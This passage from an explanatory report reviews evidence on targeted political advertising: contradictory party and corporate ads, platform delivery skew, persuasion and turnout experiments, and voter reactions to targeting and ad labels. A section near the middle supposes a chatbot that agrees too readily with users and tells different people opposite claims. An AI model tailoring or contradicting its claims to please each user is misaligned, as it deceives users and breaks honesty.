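The ads therefore differ mostly in emphasis, since each group hears about the half of the policy it would like. The exception is the phrase "state measures", which rules out the cap as well as the bans. If the ad rejected all state measures, it contradicted the other ad, much as the motorway candidate's ad did after a copywriter cut the condition about the tunnel. This verdict is tentative because it depends on a couple of words, and Dark Reading quotes only fragments of the ads, in a machine translation of ZDF's account.

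Frequent travellers could have been misled in either case. Marco Buschmann, a leading FDP member of parliament, explained in May that the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide would rise if too little money went into cleaner technology. That could make flying more expensive, which someone who had read only that the FDP opposed restrictions would hardly have expected.

noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, which later filed complaints against six other parties, writes that "some" German parties ran ads with opposing messages, but it does not describe any. The other findings that Dark Reading reports are of a different kind. Diether Dehm of the Left Party, for example, aimed ads that cast doubt on Western coronavirus vaccines at people interested in the Russian channel RT or in a well-known conspiracy theorist. He chose his audience carefully, but there is no sign that he told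 anyone else the opposite.

At least one advertiser confirmed what the extension had recorded. Rhineland-Palatinate's climate ministry, in its *Anfrage an das Umweltministerium zu Social-Media-Praxis*, admitted that its staff had targeted people Facebook had classified as interested in the Greens. The ministry called this unacceptable and said it had stopped as soon as ZDF's editors pointed it out.

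### ExxonMobil's ads to liberals and conservatives

Companies that want to influence policy also advertise to voters. In 2021, The Markup's *How Facebook's Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides* examined data from Ad Observer, a New York University browser extension similar to the German one. The extension collects the ads its volunteers see, along with Facebook's answer when a user clicks "Why am I seeing this ad?". Between June 2020 and March 2021, it collected 18 ExxonMobil ads aimed at liberals and 15 aimed at conservatives.

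The company showed liberals ads about its work on capturing carbon. It told conservatives that oil and gas are "THE engine that powers America’s economy" and asked for their help to keep "unnecessary regulations" from slowing energy growth.

A company can capture carbon and lobby against regulation at the same time, so this too is selective emphasis. The Markup says only that many of the ads implied contradictory attitudes to the urgency of climate change. Similarly, the motorway candidate told commuters about one of her votes and conservationists about the other. Nothing in either set of ads is shown to be false, yet a liberal and a conservative who relied on them would probably disagree about what ExxonMobil wants.

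The Markup also found milder examples. Comcast, the cable company, chose a different topic for each audience, telling liberals about internet access for low-income children and telling conservatives that it was the "#1 employer of veterans". A campaign to open Florida's party primaries to all voters changed only its framing, telling liberals that the measure would give a say to "every voter" and telling conservatives that it would give one to "every American taxpayer".

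The Markup acknowledges that Facebook doesn't disclose all of an advertiser's targeting choices, so ExxonMobil may have aimed the same ads at other political groups too. If conservatives also got the carbon-capture ads, the evidence that ExxonMobil tailored its messages to people's politics would be very weak.

### How often campaigns contradict themselves

Commentators have worried since the mid-2010s that politicians would use targeted ads to make conflicting promises. According to The Markup, few examples had surfaced by 2021. Candidates often chose a different topic for each group, such as crime for married women and Social Security for older people, which is different from making conflicting promises. The Markup also found that relatively few political advertisers aimed ads at partisans on both sides, and most of those that did were trade groups or ballot measure campaigns.

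The second finding helps to explain the first, because an advertiser that talks only to its own side has less reason to contradict itself. Hove's research in other countries, according to the University of Amsterdam, also shows that parties use targeted ads mostly to energise existing supporters. But supporters can disagree with each other, and a party whose voters include both commuters and conservationists could still be tempted to promise each group something different.

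Sending contradictory messages also takes more work than it may seem. Bridget Barrett, then a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, told The Markup why most companies don't split their messages by party: "Good, consistent branding is hard enough to do for one audience." The same is presumably true for a small campaign team.

The large studies of ad archives measure how much campaigns target and whom. *Who Do Parties Target?* drew on more than 54,000 advertisers in elections between 2020 and 2022 and found targeting nearly everywhere. A related article, *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024), looks at how targeting strategies differ by country and party. Neither result shows what any of the ads claimed, and a party can target heavily while telling everyone the same thing.

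The most detailed data come from the German election in which the FDP ran its two climate ads. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) analysed 81,549 ads that cost €9.8 million and appeared more than 1.1 billion times. They found that 72.3% used at least one targeting criterion besides age, gender and location.

That figure at first seems to conflict with Hove's conclusion that most political ads rely on age and location. Part of the explanation is that Hove covered close to 100 countries, while Bär and colleagues covered only Germany. Another part is that the 72.3% includes ads that exclude a single interest group and are otherwise open to everybody, and German parties tended to use criteria to exclude people rather than to select them. Bär and colleagues infer that most parties started from a broad audience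 and let Facebook find the right people within it. So targeting was very common in Germany, but much of it was probably not very precise.

The FDP also stands out in these data for the volume of its advertising. In early September 2021 it was running a very large number of very cheap ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to the University of Mainz's *Weekly Analyse der Posts & Ads zur Bundestagswahl 21* (2021). Medienanstalt NRW's *BTW22 Political Advertisement* reports that the Greens spent the most on Facebook ads, but the FDP's ads appeared more often than any other party's. A party that runs that many ads has more chances to contradict itself, whether deliberately or because nobody checks them all against each other.

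According to the Syracuse report, outside groups' ads that named a presidential candidate appeared about 5 billion times on Facebook and Instagram in the 2024 campaign. Future Coalition PAC, the worst known case of contradictory messaging, accounted for roughly 0.4% of those appearances. That share doesn't show how common contradictions were, because it covers only one sender already known for them.

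Blatant contradictions by major candidates are probably rare, since few cases have been found even though journalists and rival campaigns have every reason to expose them and ad archives make the search fairly easy. The short list of cases is much weaker evidence about local candidates and obscure groups, whose ads attract little scrutiny, and about subtle differences like the FDP's, which a reader can judge only with some knowledge of the party's policy.

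### Audiences the advertiser didn't choose

Two groups of voters can also see different ads without the advertiser intending it. *Facebook Ads* (2020), a study of ads about migration in Italy, found that most parties' immigration ads reached a more male audience than their ads usually did. The researchers took this as a sign of microtargeting but saw two possible causes. The parties may have aimed those ads at men, or men may have engaged with them more, so that Facebook showed them to more men.

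Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, ran an experiment to isolate Facebook's effect on who sees political ads. They registered as a political advertiser and spent about $13,700 on ads with content from real Democratic and Republican campaigns. The ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the platform. The researchers then used voter registration records to work out which party's voters each ad had reached.

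Registered Democrats made up more than 65% of the people who saw the Democratic ads and less than 40% of those who saw the Republican ones. For politically neutral ads, the share was 47%. The gap was wider when the researchers targeted people whom Facebook had classified as liberal or conservative.

Facebook's ad pricing can make it more expensive for campaigns to reach people who don't share their politics. The company holds an automatic auction each time it has space for an ad, and it favours ads it predicts the user will find relevant. Ali and colleagues aimed one ad for the left-wing Democrat Bernie Sanders and one for Donald Trump at the same conservative audience. A thousand views cost $15.39 for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad, so the ad that didn't match the audience's politics cost about 40% more. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people and the Trump ad reached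 7,588. The pattern reversed with a liberal audience.

These differences might have arisen only because conservatives ignored the Sanders ad and Facebook's software learned from that. To test this, the researchers ran ads that looked neutral to users but appeared, to Facebook's software, to lead to a candidate's website. Delivery was still skewed even though users had nothing partisan to react to, so Facebook was deciding at least partly in advance who should see each ad.

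Ali and colleagues studied only their own ads, and the effect disappeared when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. But Bär and colleagues also found gaps between the intended and actual audiences in real campaigns. Every large German party except the far-right AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted, while the AfD reached an older one. The AfD also reached about 13% more men than it had targeted, and the Greens reached 5% more women.

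Suppose the motorway candidate buys two ads, one about the twenty minutes and one about the marsh, and asks Facebook to show both to everyone in the region. Commuters may well see mostly the first and conservationists mostly the second, as if she had targeted them. If the two ads conflict, hardly anybody will notice, although she did not try to hide it. Ali and colleagues point out that advertisers who choose a broad audience may give the platform even more say over who sees which ad.

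Figures on who saw an ad are therefore poor evidence of what a campaign intended, and records of the criteria it selected are much better. Future Coalition PAC picked its own ZIP codes, and the explanations the extensions collected from Facebook also list advertisers' choices. The Italian study had only audience figures, so it could not distinguish between the two causes.

### What the archives leave out

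Records of those choices are harder to find than the ads. In 2021 Facebook did not share targeting information with the general public, so ZDF and The Markup had to rely on volunteers. People who install an extension because a late-night show or a university asked them to are not typical voters, and the extension can record only the ads that advertisers chose to show people like them. An ad aimed at a group with few volunteers could go unrecorded.

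Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since published some targeting data. Votta, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who worked on the study of 113 elections, notes that the data covers only the previous 7, 30 or 90 days, so anyone who wants a longer record has to keep collecting it. The data can also be wrong. During the 2025 German election, Who Targets Me warned on its *Demographics* page that Meta's data showed no targeting by age even though parties were using it.

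Archives also miss ads that nobody has labelled as political. Facebook did not treat most of the ExxonMobil ads as political, so it disclosed nothing about their cost. When The Markup asked, Facebook said some should have carried the label and took those down, but it did not say which ones.

Coverage also varies between platforms. The Syracuse researchers write that they could not track ads on TikTok, Google, YouTube or Snapchat as they could on Facebook and Instagram. Their method needs bulk access to the data. Google's and Snapchat's public records were enough for reporters who already knew which group they were looking for, because checking a group already under suspicion is much easier than finding one.

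Even a perfect archive would not flag contradictions. No platform routinely tests for them, and the large studies didn't either. Bär and colleagues mention conflicting messages as one danger of targeting, but they measured targeting, cost and reach. The Italian researchers suggest that software for analysing text and images could show which views the ads promote, but they leave that for later work.

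One difficulty is the number of comparisons. The German data cover six parties, counting the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party as one. Even if each had run an equal share of the 81,549 ads, there would be more than 550 million same-party pairs. Many are repeat purchases of one ad, and sorting the ads by topic would remove most of the other pairs. A language model could probably screen the rest. Somebody would still have to decide whether two claims can both be true, and the FDP's ads show that this can require the party's manifesto as well as the exact wording.

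### Why the short list says little about chatbots

Contradictory campaign ads seem to be rare mainly because few political advertisers talk to both sides. A popular chatbot talks to both sides all day, often about the same question. It can also word its answer differently for each user with no extra work, whereas a campaign has to write and approve a second ad. The rarity of contradictory campaign ads is therefore no reason to expect chatbots to contradict themselves rarely.

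The experiment by Ali and colleagues is a closer parallel to AI that tailors its claims than the Future Coalition ads are. Facebook's software showed people different political messages based on their predicted views, without any campaign requesting it. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users can have a similar effect. It may also make a new claim for each user, whereas Facebook's software only chose among existing ads.

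The methods that exposed these cases would also need to change for chatbots. An ad is a fixed text that reaches many people, so ZDF's volunteers could collect both versions of the FDP's ad with some 17,000 browsers. If the same volunteers donated their chatbot conversations, researchers would have much less to compare, because hardly any two would contain the same question in the same words.

A chatbot's answers may be easier to judge than campaign ads when they conflict on facts, such as a motorway's effect on traffic, because a researcher can check them against the evidence. They may be harder to judge when the chatbot tells one person that the road is a good idea and another that it is a bad one, because there is no manifesto to show which of those, if either, is its usual position.

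## Experiments on whether targeted campaign messages persuade better

Campaigns pay for voter data because they expect a message chosen for its audience to change more minds than one meant for everybody. Researchers have tested this in surveys and in real elections, but many of the tests compare targeted messages with no message or with a message picked at random. Neither comparison measures the benefit of targeting, because a campaign without data on individual voters can still test its ads and send everyone the best one.

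### The gain over the best single ad

Suppose a group that wants the motorway built has two ads. Ad A is about the twenty minutes drivers would save, and ad B is about the tunnel that would protect the marsh. Half the voters are commuters and half are conservationists. The table gives the rise in support for the motorway, in percentage points.

| What the group does | Commuters | Conservationists | Average |
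|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone ad A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shows everyone ad B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Picks an ad at random for each voter | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Shows each group its better ad | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The best single ad, A, averages 2.5 points. Targeting averages 3.5, a gain of 1 point over A. A researcher who compared targeting with random ads would report a gain of 1.25 points, and one who compared it with no ads would report 3.5.

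Targeting helps here only because the two groups respond best to different ads. If ad A instead raised support by 4 points among commuters and 2 among conservationists, and ad B raised it by 3 and 1, ad A would be the better choice for both groups. The voter data would then not help the campaign choose between the ads, even though commuters would still be easier to persuade.

Mistakes in grouping voters quickly reduce the gain. If errors in the data cause a share e of each group to see the wrong ad, the average effect is 3.5 − 2.5e. The gain falls by half, to 0.5 points, if one voter in five sees the wrong ad, and disappears if two in five do. With more mistakes than that, showing everyone ad A would have worked better.

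The group can also be wrong about which ad works on whom, because it has to find out by experiment and effects this small are hard to measure. If it tests each ad on 500 commuters and 500 conservationists, and about half of them support the road, it will pick the wrong ad by chance about one time in six for commuters and one time in four for conservationists. On average, these errors cut the gain over ad A roughly in half. The problem gets worse as a campaign divides voters more finely, because each segment has fewer people to test the ads on.

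### One trait was enough

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeting with showing everyone the best single ad in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they recruited more than 23,000 people online in 2022 and tested video ads about two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and universal basic income. A control group got only basic information about the policy, and everyone else watched one of the ads. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

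They then ran a second round with more than 5,000 people. One group was again a control. The others saw the ad that had done best in the first round, a random ad, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on them. The researchers also varied how many characteristics of each person the model was given, from one to four.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. In the motorway example, the gain is 40%. A large percentage gain can still be a small change in support. If the best single ad moves support by 3 points, a 70% improvement adds only about 2 more. David Rand, one of the researchers, described targeting as useful but "clearly not mind control".

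Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit, probably for two reasons. An American's party already predicts much of their ideology and values, so the other characteristics add little information. Each extra characteristic also leaves fewer people of each type in the training data, which makes the predictions less reliable. Rand also pointed out that a company selling widgets sees who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely finds out how its ads affected anyone's vote.

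Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, uses "microtargeting" only when a campaign defines segments by at least two characteristics. By that definition, Tappin and colleagues found a benefit from targeting by one characteristic but no extra benefit from microtargeting. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an experiment with AI-written messages, found no evidence that customised messages were more persuasive than a generic one.

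The benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller still in a second experiment, where the model chose which policy to raise with each person. In the first experiment, the policy was fixed and the model chose the ad. A plausible reason for the smaller benefit is that some opinions are easier to change than others, whatever a person's party. If most people's opinions are easier to change on policy X than on policy Y, a campaign should talk to nearly everyone about X, and targeting adds little.

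If the main result also holds for conversations, a chatbot would not need a detailed profile of the user to tailor its arguments effectively. Correctly guessing which party the user supports might provide most of the benefit.

### Differences between voters and differences between ads

Three years earlier, a large set of experiments had suggested that campaigns could gain little from targeting. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked about the candidates. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

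The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in swing states and elsewhere, and for attack ads and positive ones. The researchers concluded that the small averages did not mask large effects on particular kinds of voters.

This conflicts less with Tappin and colleagues than it seems to. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but far fewer presumably had firm opinions of a particular immigration bill. Two groups can also respond about equally on average even though a different ad works best for each. In the motorway example, the average effect of the two ads is 2.5 points among commuters and 2 among conservationists, so a researcher who saw only those averages would think targeting was pointless.

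Ads vary more in how well they persuade than Coppock and colleagues could detect with 1,000 or 2,000 people a week. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, so an ad could easily be 50% better or worse than average.

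Nobody seems to be good at predicting which ads will succeed. Hewitt and colleagues coded the ads for features that academics or consultants believe are persuasive, such as a negative tone, new facts about the candidate, or testimonials. None reliably predicted success, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. In the researchers' simulations, a campaign often did best by spending more than 10% of its media budget on testing ads.

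A campaign can gain a good deal by testing its ads and showing everyone the most persuasive one, which requires no data about individual voters. Comparing targeted ads with a randomly chosen ad can therefore be misleading.

Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a random ad as the baseline but tried to correct for this. On 28 October 2020, 1,500 Americans each watched one of five real ads against Joe Biden, assigned at random. The ads had clearly different audiences. One was about gun rights, for example, and another was about veterans. Software trained on the results then picked an ad for each of 900 more people based on nine characteristics, such as age, income and party.

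Targeting had no detectable effect overall or among supporters of either party. But among the 586 people who had no party and hadn't yet voted, it raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut intentions to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of the effect on these voters to better matching of ads to people, and almost none to showing the stronger ads more often.

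A 7-point gain is hard to believe. It is about nine times the effect Hewitt and colleagues found for an average ad in the same presidential race, and it is only the added effect of choosing an ad over showing a random one. The result on voting intentions also lost statistical significance under a different method. Everyone in the targeted group took the survey after everyone in the other group. The gap was short and the two groups looked alike, but this design is weaker than random assignment. Coppock and colleagues warn about this kind of finding in general. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from their 59 comparisons, readers would have seen four striking effects and could have invented reasons for each.

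A British experiment compared individually targeted messages with the best single message and got a less favourable result for targeting. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, assembled climate messages from interchangeable parts, including an emotional opening and pledges on energy, buildings and transport. They asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between pairs of messages. They used the answers to build one message from the most popular parts and to train a model to assemble a separate message for each person.

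The general message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. The individually tailored messages beat it only among people already in favour of climate action. When the researchers gave people messages that the model predicted they would dislike, support fell by more than it rose among people who got messages they were predicted to like. Sorace and colleagues worry that this makes the technique more useful for turning people against a policy than for winning them over.

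### Votes in real elections

In all these experiments, participants had to look at an ad and were questioned straight afterwards. Outside a survey, people scroll past ads and forget them. Carnes and Henderson (2025) found that campaign postcards changed attitudes in a survey experiment only if participants had to pay attention to them. They then tried postcards with scratch-off panels, meant to catch the eye, in a real campaign, and these worked no better than ordinary ones.

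In a field experiment before the 2018 municipal election in the Dutch city of Utrecht, Dobber asked residents which local issue mattered most to them and sent some of them a card about it in the style of the Labour Party. The card made recipients say they were more likely to vote for the party, but Dobber found no increase in actual votes. With 51 people in one group, 35 in the other, and 16 parties on the ballot, the experiment had little chance of detecting one.

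*The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023) used a far larger sample, 871,479 registered voters in Texas. They were under 40 and lived in or near big cities, and a progressive organisation considered them unlikely to vote in the 2018 midterms. Haenschen randomly assigned 40,000 of them to each of four series of Facebook ads, on abortion rights, healthcare, immigration and gun control, and left the rest as a control group. The ads ran for seven weeks, and Haenschen then checked state voting records to see who had voted.

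The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall. In congressional districts with a close race, the abortion rights ads raised turnout by 1.66 percentage points, mainly among women. The other three series had no detectable effect in those districts.

The 1.66-point increase gives some support to targeting, but it comes from one message in one kind of district, after comparisons across several messages and several kinds of voter. Haenschen corrected for the number of messages, but some risk of a chance finding remains. The effect is also surprisingly large. Facebook showed the average ad to only about 35% of the people on the list, and if the same was true in these districts, turnout among those who saw the ads must have risen by nearly 5 points. Even if the effect is real, the organisation learned about it only after the election, and Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that the same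 message might not work again in the next one.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire ad campaign, addressing a common criticism that field experiments test too few ads to matter. Acronym, a left-leaning group, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads for Biden and against Trump in five swing states. It randomly excluded some voters from the campaign so that researchers could compare them with the rest. People in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each.

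Acronym's campaign made no difference to average turnout across 2 million voters. It raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The difference between those two effects was only just statistically significant. If it is real, Acronym could have got more for its money by concentrating on Biden leaners, or on both Biden and Trump leaners, because the voters in between hardly responded. That gain would come from choosing whom to address, so a campaign could get it even with only one message. The researchers had no data on whom people voted for, so they couldn't tell whether the ads also changed votes.

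*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, in which researchers worked with Meta to remove all political ads from some volunteers' feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. The sample had 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For another group on Facebook, the researchers removed only ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as a list of supporters or a lookalike audience. This cut the number of presidential campaign ads these people saw from 4.7 a week to about 0.6.

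Removing the targeted ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Trump, and neither did removing all the ads. One estimate suggested that removing the targeted ads had slightly increased votes for Trump, but Allcott and colleagues think this was probably chance, since removing all the ads did not have the same effect.

These results are weak evidence of how well targeted persuasion could work, because few of the ads were designed for it. Nearly half of the presidential ads on Facebook were for fundraising, and only about a quarter were for persuasion. Most also went to the party's own supporters, which fits the pattern Hove found in other countries. Even with a tiny effect, the ads may be worth the money. According to a research summary published by the Cato Institute, the data are compatible with up to 8.7 extra voters per $1,000, and earlier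 research estimated 6 votes per $1,000 for television.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2016 election, supports the opposite conclusion. It used a browser tool to record the ads that thousands of Americans saw, and matched these people to voting records. Some of the ads came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and one told Black voters to boycott the election. People who saw such ads were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who did not. Among the most heavily targeted group, non-white voters in swing-state counties where minorities are the majority, the difference was roughly 14%, according to PsyPost.

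These ads were not randomly assigned. Advertisers and Facebook chose who saw them, and may have picked people who were already less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues argue that users don't choose which ads they see, which removes one source of bias. They also balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, but this helps only if those characteristics capture whatever the advertisers were looking for. Their estimate is about six times the drop that Aggarwal and colleagues found among Trump leaners after eight months of ads. Lies about how to vote may well work better than ordinary campaigning, but a gap that large is a reason for caution.

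### Matching ads to personality

The best-known evidence that advertisers can gain by targeting people's personalities, as Cambridge Analytica set out to do, comes from commercial ads. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three Facebook experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes to find people who were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness to new experiences, and showed them ads written for one type or the other. One pair of cosmetics ads showed a party scene for extraverts and a quieter scene for introverts. Ads that matched people's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

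Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that these experiments were not properly randomised, because Facebook's delivery software may have shown the matching ads to people who were more likely to buy. Ali and colleagues later measured the software's effect on the delivery of political ads.

In later studies of political ads, researchers assigned people to ads, which avoids this problem, but they measured how persuasive people found the ads, which is weaker evidence than votes or purchases. In three studies by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, participants found ads that matched their personality more persuasive, even when a warning came with the ad. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies with partly AI-written ads, describes its effects as "rather small".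 It calculates that if 100,000 people saw an ad that matched their personality exactly instead of one with a typical mismatch, 2,490 more of them would be persuaded, and adds that a few thousand votes can decide an election.

But "persuaded" here means that someone rated the ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. People can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their vote. Stafford also objects, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, that the difference between one ad and another was far larger than the difference between matched and mismatched ads. A campaign would therefore gain more from a better ad than from a personality profile of every voter, as Hewitt and colleagues' archive would also suggest.

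### When the messages contradict each other

In nearly all these experiments, the topic or argument varies, but all of a sender's messages support the same side. All five of Jacobs-Harukawa's ads attacked Biden, and a voter who saw them all would have found different complaints but no obvious contradiction. Hardly any experiment tests a sender who promises one group the opposite of what it promises another.

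A candidate could gain much more from targeting by making contradictory promises to different groups. Suppose the motorway candidate's promise to vote for the road raises her support by 4 points among commuters and lowers it by 4 among conservationists, and a promise to vote against it does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, making either promise to everyone gains her nothing overall. If she makes each promise only to the group that likes it, she gains 4 points in each. Targeting the two ads for the motorway added only 1 point, because even the wrong ad raised support a little, whereas the wrong promise lowers it.

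The climate experiment by Sorace and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because its messages contained policy pledges. On transport, for example, one person could be promised a ban and another a tax incentive. A government could adopt both, so the pledges need not conflict, and the researchers did not test what happens if recipients compare them. They found that unwelcome messages do more harm than welcome ones do good, which suggests that a sender with opposed audiences could gain a lot by hiding each promise from the group that would dislike it.

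The modest gains in these experiments therefore don't show how much a campaign or chatbot could gain by contradicting itself. A chatbot that picks the argument most likely to appeal to a commuter is doing roughly what Tappin and colleagues tested. The experiments did not measure the effect of telling the commuter that the road is a good idea and the conservationist that it is a bad one.

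## How voters react when they learn that a message was targeted

Voters could discourage campaigns from tailoring messages by punishing those that do, but only if they find out about the tailoring and think worse of the sender for it. In surveys, many people say they would think worse of the sender. In experiments, participants mostly punish candidates for what a message promises, and learning that the message was targeted at them makes much less difference.

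### When the wrong people see an appeal

The best-known evidence of a penalty comes from *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013). In several survey experiments, Americans rated a fictional congressional candidate called Williams. Some read that he would work hard for the middle class, which most Americans consider themselves part of. Others read that he would represent a narrower group. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* lists these groups as union households, gun owners, born-again Christians and Latinos.

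Latinos rated Williams about the same out of 100 whichever pledge they read. Non-Latinos rated him about 25 points lower after reading the pledge to Latinos than after reading the pledge to the middle class. Hersh and Schaffner conclude that "mistargeted" voters, who see an appeal meant for someone else, penalise candidates enough to cancel out the gains from targeting.

Campaigns often target people who don't belong to the intended group. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people they target as Latino don't identify as Latino. A voter database that campaigns use listed Hersh himself as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish. If a quarter of recipients are outside the group and each rates the candidate 25 points lower, the appeal has to gain more than 8 points among actual Latinos to break even.

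Some appeals gain much more than that. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner 2011), an early version of the study, describes a single experiment with 2,500 people that also varied the candidate's party. When Williams was a Republican and promised to work for religious conservatives instead of the middle class, born-again Christians became over 20 points more likely to support him. The estimates imply a loss of about 30 points among everyone else, so the appeal would gain more support than it lost as long as fewer than about 43% of recipients were not born-again Christians. A Democrat who made the same promise gained nothing among born-again Christians.

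In these experiments, nobody told participants that a campaign had picked the message for a particular audience. Non-Latinos rated Williams lower for his promise, probably because they expected him to put another group's interests first. The 25 points therefore measure the penalty for a promise that reaches the wrong people, which would be the same if Williams had made it on television. A campaign can avoid some of this penalty by not naming the group. For example, the motorway candidate's ad about the twenty minutes needn't mention commuters, and a conservationist who saw it by mistake would then have less reason to feel overlooked.

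Voters who see messages meant for others sometimes like the candidate less and sometimes more, according to Kang's (2024) *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*. In that study, 1,137 American adults saw messages from a fictional Senate candidate, based on a real campaign's emails and television ads. In real campaigns, speeches that fire up a candidate's base can put off undecided voters when the media cover the speeches widely, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns*. That fits the penalty Hersh and Schaffner found, and it again depends on the message reaching people outside its intended audience.

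### What people say about targeting

In spring 2012, Turow, Delli Carpini and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American internet users by telephone for *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (2012). They asked whether people wanted the websites they visited to show them political ads "tailored to your interests", and 86% said no. Fewer people rejected tailored product ads (61%), news (56%) or discounts (46%).

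The interviewers also described a campaign that buys information about people, sends them ads "with messages it thinks will appeal to you", and sends their neighbours different ones. Asked how they would react if a candidate they supported did this, 64% said they would be less likely to vote for that candidate, 29% said it would make no difference, and 4% said they would be more likely to. The question combined buying data with tailoring messages, so some of the 64% may have objected only to the campaign buying their data.

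Turow and colleagues caution that these answers don't necessarily predict how people vote. Another survey result supports this, since 77% of respondents thought some candidates were already doing what the question described. Campaigns across the political spectrum were using such methods that year, so a voter who objected would have struggled to find a candidate to switch to, and candidates had little to fear from using them.

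People in more recent surveys were more accepting of targeting, at least when asked a more specific question. *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* (Bon, Dommett and colleagues, 2024) used surveys from the 2020 American and the 2021 German and Dutch elections. The surveys asked how acceptable it is for political campaigns to use various types of personal information "to target their ads and messages at voters". The table gives the percentage who answered "fairly" or "very" acceptable, leaving out people who didn't know.

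| Information used | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 78 | 71 | 67 |
| Age | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| Gender | 57 | 44 | 45 |
| Personality profile | 50 | 44 | 29 |
| Religious views | 47 | 32 | 45 |
| Sexual orientation | 39 | 27 | 21 |

The Dutch figures are less comparable, because the Dutch survey asked people only about the kinds of information they believed campaigns were using.

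In 2012, 86% of Americans rejected tailored political ads, but in 2020, 78% accepted targeting by political views. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions also differed. People can think a practice acceptable without wanting it for themselves, and the later question did not mention how campaigns get the information, which probably matters a lot. Bon and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey, also from 2020, in which 77% of Americans thought it unacceptable for social media companies to use people's online activity to show them political ads. Many people apparently object more to being watched than to getting a message that suits them.

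People also judge targeting by who does it. *Citizens' acceptance of data-driven political campaigning* (Vliegenthart, Vrielink and Dommett, 2024) reports how 14,390 people in 25 countries evaluated descriptions of political ads. Their acceptance depended especially on the issue and on whether they liked the party behind the ad. Parties mostly use targeted ads to energise their own supporters, so the people who see the ads are often those most inclined to accept them.

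### Do people notice the labels?

Persuasion knowledge is a person's understanding of when and how someone is trying to influence them. According to a theory from consumer research, people who recognise that a message is meant to persuade them become more suspicious of the sender and resist the message. Lawmakers who require labels on political ads are relying on a similar effect. For a label to work, people have to see it, understand from it what the advertiser is doing, and then discount the ad.

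In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of 177 people as they looked at political ads on Facebook. The ads carried Facebook's old "Sponsored" label, its newer label, which also names who paid, or a more prominent label that the researchers designed. Most participants never looked directly at the label, whichever version their ads carried. The more prominent label made people more likely to remember it and to recognise the post as an ad, but it didn't change how intrusive or acceptable they found the ad.

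In a smaller eye-tracking experiment with the same main title, *Invisible transparency*, 120 people did look at Facebook's newer label. But its wording did not help them understand who had paid for the ad, so people may learn little even from a label they see.

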